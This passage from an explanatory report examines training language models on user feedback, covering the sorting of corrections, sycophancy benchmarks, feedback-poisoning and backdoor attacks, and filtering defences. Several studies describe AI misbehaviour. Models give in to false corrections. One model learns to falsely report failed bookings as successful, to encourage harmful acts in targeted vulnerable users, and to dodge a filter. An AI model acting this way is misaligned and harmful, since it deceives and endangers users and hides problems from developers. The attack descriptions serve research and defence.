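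- **Fix**, if $V(x;c)=V(x)$. Every valid answer has to satisfy the point.
- **Spec**, if $V(x;c)$ is smaller than $V(x)$ but not empty. Some valid answers satisfy the point and others don't.
- **Null**, if the point conflicts with the request, is too vague, or asks for something else.

Suppose the pasta user writes, "That's far too much salt, it should be vegan, and can you also write a poem for my sister?" The salt is a Fix, the vegan wish is a Spec and the poem is a Null. If the user had originally asked for a vegan recipe, "it should be vegan" would be a Fix. The model is therefore given the original request when it sorts the points, and is told that mentioning something later doesn't prove that the request required it.

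Fix points change the model's default behaviour through self-distillation. Spec points train a second component, which takes a new request and the model's draft answer and either keeps the draft or suggests a change. It isn't given complaints when in use, so it has to learn which wishes apply to which requests. For example, it might suggest a change if a request mentions a vegan guest, but it shouldn't for a plain pasta request. Null points are not used in training.

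Qwen3-8B sorted the points in real messages from WildFB, a dataset built from WildChat, into Fixes (19.4%), Specs (42.9%) and Nulls (37.7%). By this stricter test, only the Fixes justified a change for everybody. Li and colleagues then trained two models on 15,000 of these interactions.

| What the model learned from | Qwen3-8B, IFEval | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | Ministral-14B, IFEval | Ministral-14B, AlpacaEval |
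|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Fixes and Specs, both as defaults | 82.9 | 44.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Fixes as defaults, Specs only where they seem to apply | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

Self-distillation on whole messages made both models worse than they were before training. Kleine Buening and colleagues found small gains for Qwen3-8B on similar conversations, so the decline may depend on the data and on the training settings, which again differed between the two methods.

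The last three rows are a better test of scope. On Qwen3-8B, turning optional wishes into defaults removed nearly all the benefit of the Fixes. On Ministral, it was marginally better than ignoring the wishes. Applying them selectively worked best for both models, though part of that gain may come from the extra revision, which the other versions don't get. On these two benchmarks, the second component called for a revision for about one request in seven or eight.

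The second component also had to learn when to leave an answer alone. When Li and colleagues trained it only on examples where a change was needed, IFEval scores fell to 72.2 for Qwen3-8B and 57.6 for Ministral, far below the untrained models. A component that applies a user's wish to every draft will break instructions that some drafts already followed.

SLIFT relies on the model to sort the points correctly. A separate model, Qwen3.7-Max, agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels in each class on real messages and 88% to 93% on simulated ones, but it had no more access to the users' intentions than the first model did.

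The method also can't account for preferences specific to one user. Its second component receives the request but not the user's identity, so a vegan user who returns next week for a lasagne recipe will have to mention being vegan again. Written hypotheses about each user, like those in HypReflect, could record such preferences, but the software would still have to determine whether the first complaint was about the user's own diet or a guest's.

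## False corrections and manipulated feedback

A user who corrects a model by asking for a vegan recipe is right about their own wishes, even if the model wrongly applies the correction to everyone. Other corrections are false. If a user sincerely believes that a right answer is wrong, the model should keep its answer. Users may also lie to change what the model tells other people, and the developer should keep those messages out of the training data. Even honest users' feedback becomes unreliable if the model learns to influence how they react.

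### When the user is sincerely wrong

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true. One form is giving up a correct answer because the user says it is wrong.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up bridges and roofs. Each model first solved the problems. A simulated student then gave it a correct solution, insisted that the solution was wrong, said that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was.

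The researchers counted how often a model rejected a student's correct solution to a problem the model had solved itself. The rate was 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model. A model's skill at the problems poorly predicted whether it would confirm correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed the student's correct work only 78% of the time, barely more often than GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved 64.5%.

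The researchers never asked the models a neutral question about correct work, so some models may have rejected correct work even without pressure. A conflicting answer key is also evidence, and a tutor who couldn't check the work would be right to take it seriously, but these models could check the work.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied pressure for longer. A language model played a user who held a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, made a new argument every turn, and never gave in. The table shows how many of 100 false beliefs each model had endorsed by a given turn.

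| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 |

These figures include two to eight beliefs per model that the model failed to correct at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, which may have biased its own score, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts. The models gave in less often when the user defended a stereotype, doing so in 20% to 62% of cases by turn 25.

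Few people would argue with a model for 25 turns, but five is plausible. Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models. In the turns they analysed where these models gave in, the reasoning still contained the right answer 50% to 89% of the time. In one conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie, but the model agreed anyway.

When a model gives in to a user's mistaken objection, the record looks just like a successful correction, since the user objects, the model revises its answer and the dispute ends. Training on the revised answer teaches the model the user's mistake. Self-distillation has the same weakness, because a teacher that defers to a false complaint gives the right answer a lower probability, and the student learns to do the same.

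### When pushback repairs an answer

A model that never backed down would be no better, because it couldn't learn from true corrections. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how often a model abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones on multiple-choice questions when the user doubted every answer without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens in reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 71.7%. With a limit of 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% and corrected 12.3%, and its accuracy fell slightly.

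Suppose a model is right with probability $a$, abandons a share $k$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones. Pushback raises accuracy if $(1-a)c > ak$, or

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}$$

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the limit is about 76%, and the model started below it.

This condition is harder to meet for more accurate models. GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of the truss problems. A model that accurate gains from indiscriminate pushback only if it corrects its wrong answers at more than 32 times the rate at which it abandons right ones. If it corrected half its wrong answers, it could abandon only about 1.5% of the right ones without losing accuracy overall. Real users are more discriminating than Lee's. If they object to wrong answers ten times as often as to right ones, the required ratio falls from 32 to about three.

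Lee used open models with at most eight billion parameters, and other results differ. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges broke right answers but didn't repair wrong ones. Reply length may explain some of the disagreement, since short replies hid most of the repairs in Lee's experiment. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5 was the only model that was neither very sycophantic nor, with one exception, stubborn, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano gave in easily. Results also vary with the wording of the challenge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy benchmark, points out that each benchmark uses its own fixed form of pushback, so rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

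Attempts to make a model resist false corrections can also make it resist valid ones. Lee changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity in a direction associated with keeping right answers. This cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning in this test, so the two effects might be easier to separate when it can reason first. Lee also tried prompting the model to keep its answer unless it had grounds to change it, which made no clear difference.

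### When the user lies

A sincere but mistaken correction in one conversation does little harm to other users unless the developer trains on it. A hostile user gives false corrections hoping that the developer will train on them.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) studied an attacker who could only write prompts and vote the model's answers up or down, so the attack used ratings rather than corrections. The researchers simulated the votes, mixed them with ordinary preference data and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on the result. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

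One target was a false claim about an invented animal. The model chose this claim over the truth 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at such scores would have missed the problem.

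The false claims were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. At ordinary volumes of hostile examples, the model reverted to its earlier answers unless the false claim was offered as an option. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure coding practices transferred more easily, appearing in 60% of open-ended coding answers at the standard volume. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing behavior is easier than overwriting facts it has learned.

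The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single up or down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, the false claim about the animal appeared in about 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open-ended answers. On these figures, the attack was far weaker against DPO, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods as comparably vulnerable.

Honest feedback from other users didn't dilute the attack much, because honest users vote on thousands of unrelated topics while every hostile vote pushes the same claim. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) for the more general finding that an attack's success depends on the number of malicious examples, not their share of the data. Commercial systems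 may have safeguards that these experiments lacked.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment in which hostile users plant false claims in a model's weights through written corrections. The closest study is *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which examines an agent that keeps written instructions for itself. A language model compares the agent's answers with reference answers, works out what went wrong and edits the instructions. The attacker contributes some of the tasks and falsifies their reference answers, hoping to plant a hidden rule that applies only when a particular marker appears.

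On short factual questions, the attack worked in all three runs. The agent gave the attacker's answer to all 200 test questions with the marker and to none of the 200 without it. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was almost the same as after honest training. On spreadsheet tasks, none of the three runs kept the exact rule. The editing model tended to generalise from the false examples and drop the specific details that the attack needed.

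A false reference answer is closer to a false demonstration than to a correction, so this experiment doesn't settle how well hostile corrections would work. It does show that storing lessons as text, rather than in a model's weights, lets a developer delete a bad one directly. In the run that Koh and colleagues examined, deleting the planted rule from the instructions removed the behaviour.

### When the model influences the user

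Feedback can be bad even if a developer excludes every user who lies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. They repeatedly collected votes on the model's conversations with these users and trained it on those votes.

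In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. They voted for answers that encouraged them, so the model learned to give those answers.

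Williams and colleagues then set up the therapy users so that only 2% responded well to harmful encouragement. Details in each user's background hinted at which group they belonged to. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training, since those tests didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

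Language models simulated all the users, and the researchers chose situations in which pleasing a user conflicts with helping them. The experiments therefore show that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it would do so with real people. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the results weren't specific to one model.

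In April 2025, ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, had a related problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

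The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. The user trials drew on the same kinds of votes as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

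OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the votes, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It also doesn't suggest that the model singled out vulnerable people. The company promised to test for sycophancy, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, and to let volunteers try some updates early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. That is also a reason not to pool their votes into one reward.

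However, preference training may not be the source of most sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. When the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models had between three and eight billion parameters and learned from prepared datasets, whereas Williams and colleagues' model kept learning from reactions to its own latest answers, a feedback loop that is what allows a model to learn which users it can influence.

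### Whether corrections are more exposed than comparisons

Suppose a rival manufacturer wants the shoe shop to stop recommending a certain boot. If the shop learns from comparisons, the manufacturer can pay people to click on other boots, but each click conveys at most one bit, so it takes many clicks to lower the boot's score. If the shop learns from corrections, someone can write that the boot runs two sizes small. A learner that can extract five bits from a true message can extract as many from a false one, so if the software accepts the claim, it will stop showing the boot to everyone it would fit.

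A developer can check a correction that states a fact. A click on a preferred response gives no reason, and dishonest clicks show up only as odd patterns across many users. Programs can test a claim that some code crashes, and a search can test a claim about the news. Corrections about taste lack this advantage because nobody can check a statement like "I find it ugly". However, a lie about taste does little harm if the software applies it only to the liar's own account.

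Checking a correction works only if the checker isn't swayed by pressure from the user. In the truss experiments, every model found at least 90% of the errors when a simulated student simply asked whether flawed work was correct, but some of the same models rejected correct work when the student insisted it was wrong. This suggests that a system could extract the claim from a complaint and have a separate model assess it without seeing the user's insistence or appeals to authority. The separate model would still need the claim itself, because judges who didn't see users' complaints often missed real improvements.

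Some training methods already include a limited check on feedback. Text2Grad, which links each critique to passages in the answer, discards or redoes annotations whose quoted passages don't appear there. Wang and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of its annotations were wrong. The check confirms that a critique refers to the answer, but not that the critique is true. The critiques also came from GPT-4o, not from someone trying to deceive the system.

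Kleine Buening and colleagues concede that self-distillation from users' messages has no check against hostile feedback, but it does largely ignore irrelevant messages. When a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 was, the token-level advantages on the email were close to zero. This doesn't protect against false corrections, because they are relevant. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets feedback, but they didn't test the idea.

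A hostile correction therefore seems more dangerous than a hostile comparison, but easier to defend against when it concerns facts. This still needs to be tested by training the same model on equal numbers of each, with and without a fact-checker.

### Filtering the feedback

Developers can also look for dishonest users instead of false messages. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages from labels that users supplied. Half the users were honest and half were "trolls" of various kinds. The best method trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the remaining labels. It then removed users who disagreed with the predictions too often, and any labels from other users that disagreed. The table shows the classifier's final error rate.

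| Dishonest half of the users | No filtering | Users and labels filtered | All false labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyone honest) | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Reverse most labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Label everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Send only disguised unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at all of a user's labels together helped in most cases, because someone who lies once tends to lie again. It backfired against trolls who sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise. The filter relies on models trained on the same corrupted data, so it is least reliable when a troll's examples are hardest to classify. The experiment also used only two possible labels and about ten messages per user. Written corrections would give a filter more information, but a patient attacker could send many accurate corrections before sending a false one.

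*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) instead aims for a mathematical guarantee that holds even against an attacker who watches the learner and adapts. It applies this approach to a reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness and correctness. The reward model is just a weighted sum of features from an existing language network, so it is much simpler than the models developers use to train chatbots.

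These defences target bad users, so they do little about a model that manipulates honest ones. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety data into the training, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. The added data did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to see.

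The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully from the training data, regardless of how the user had voted. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking experiment, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which training still rewarded because the filter was less likely to catch it.
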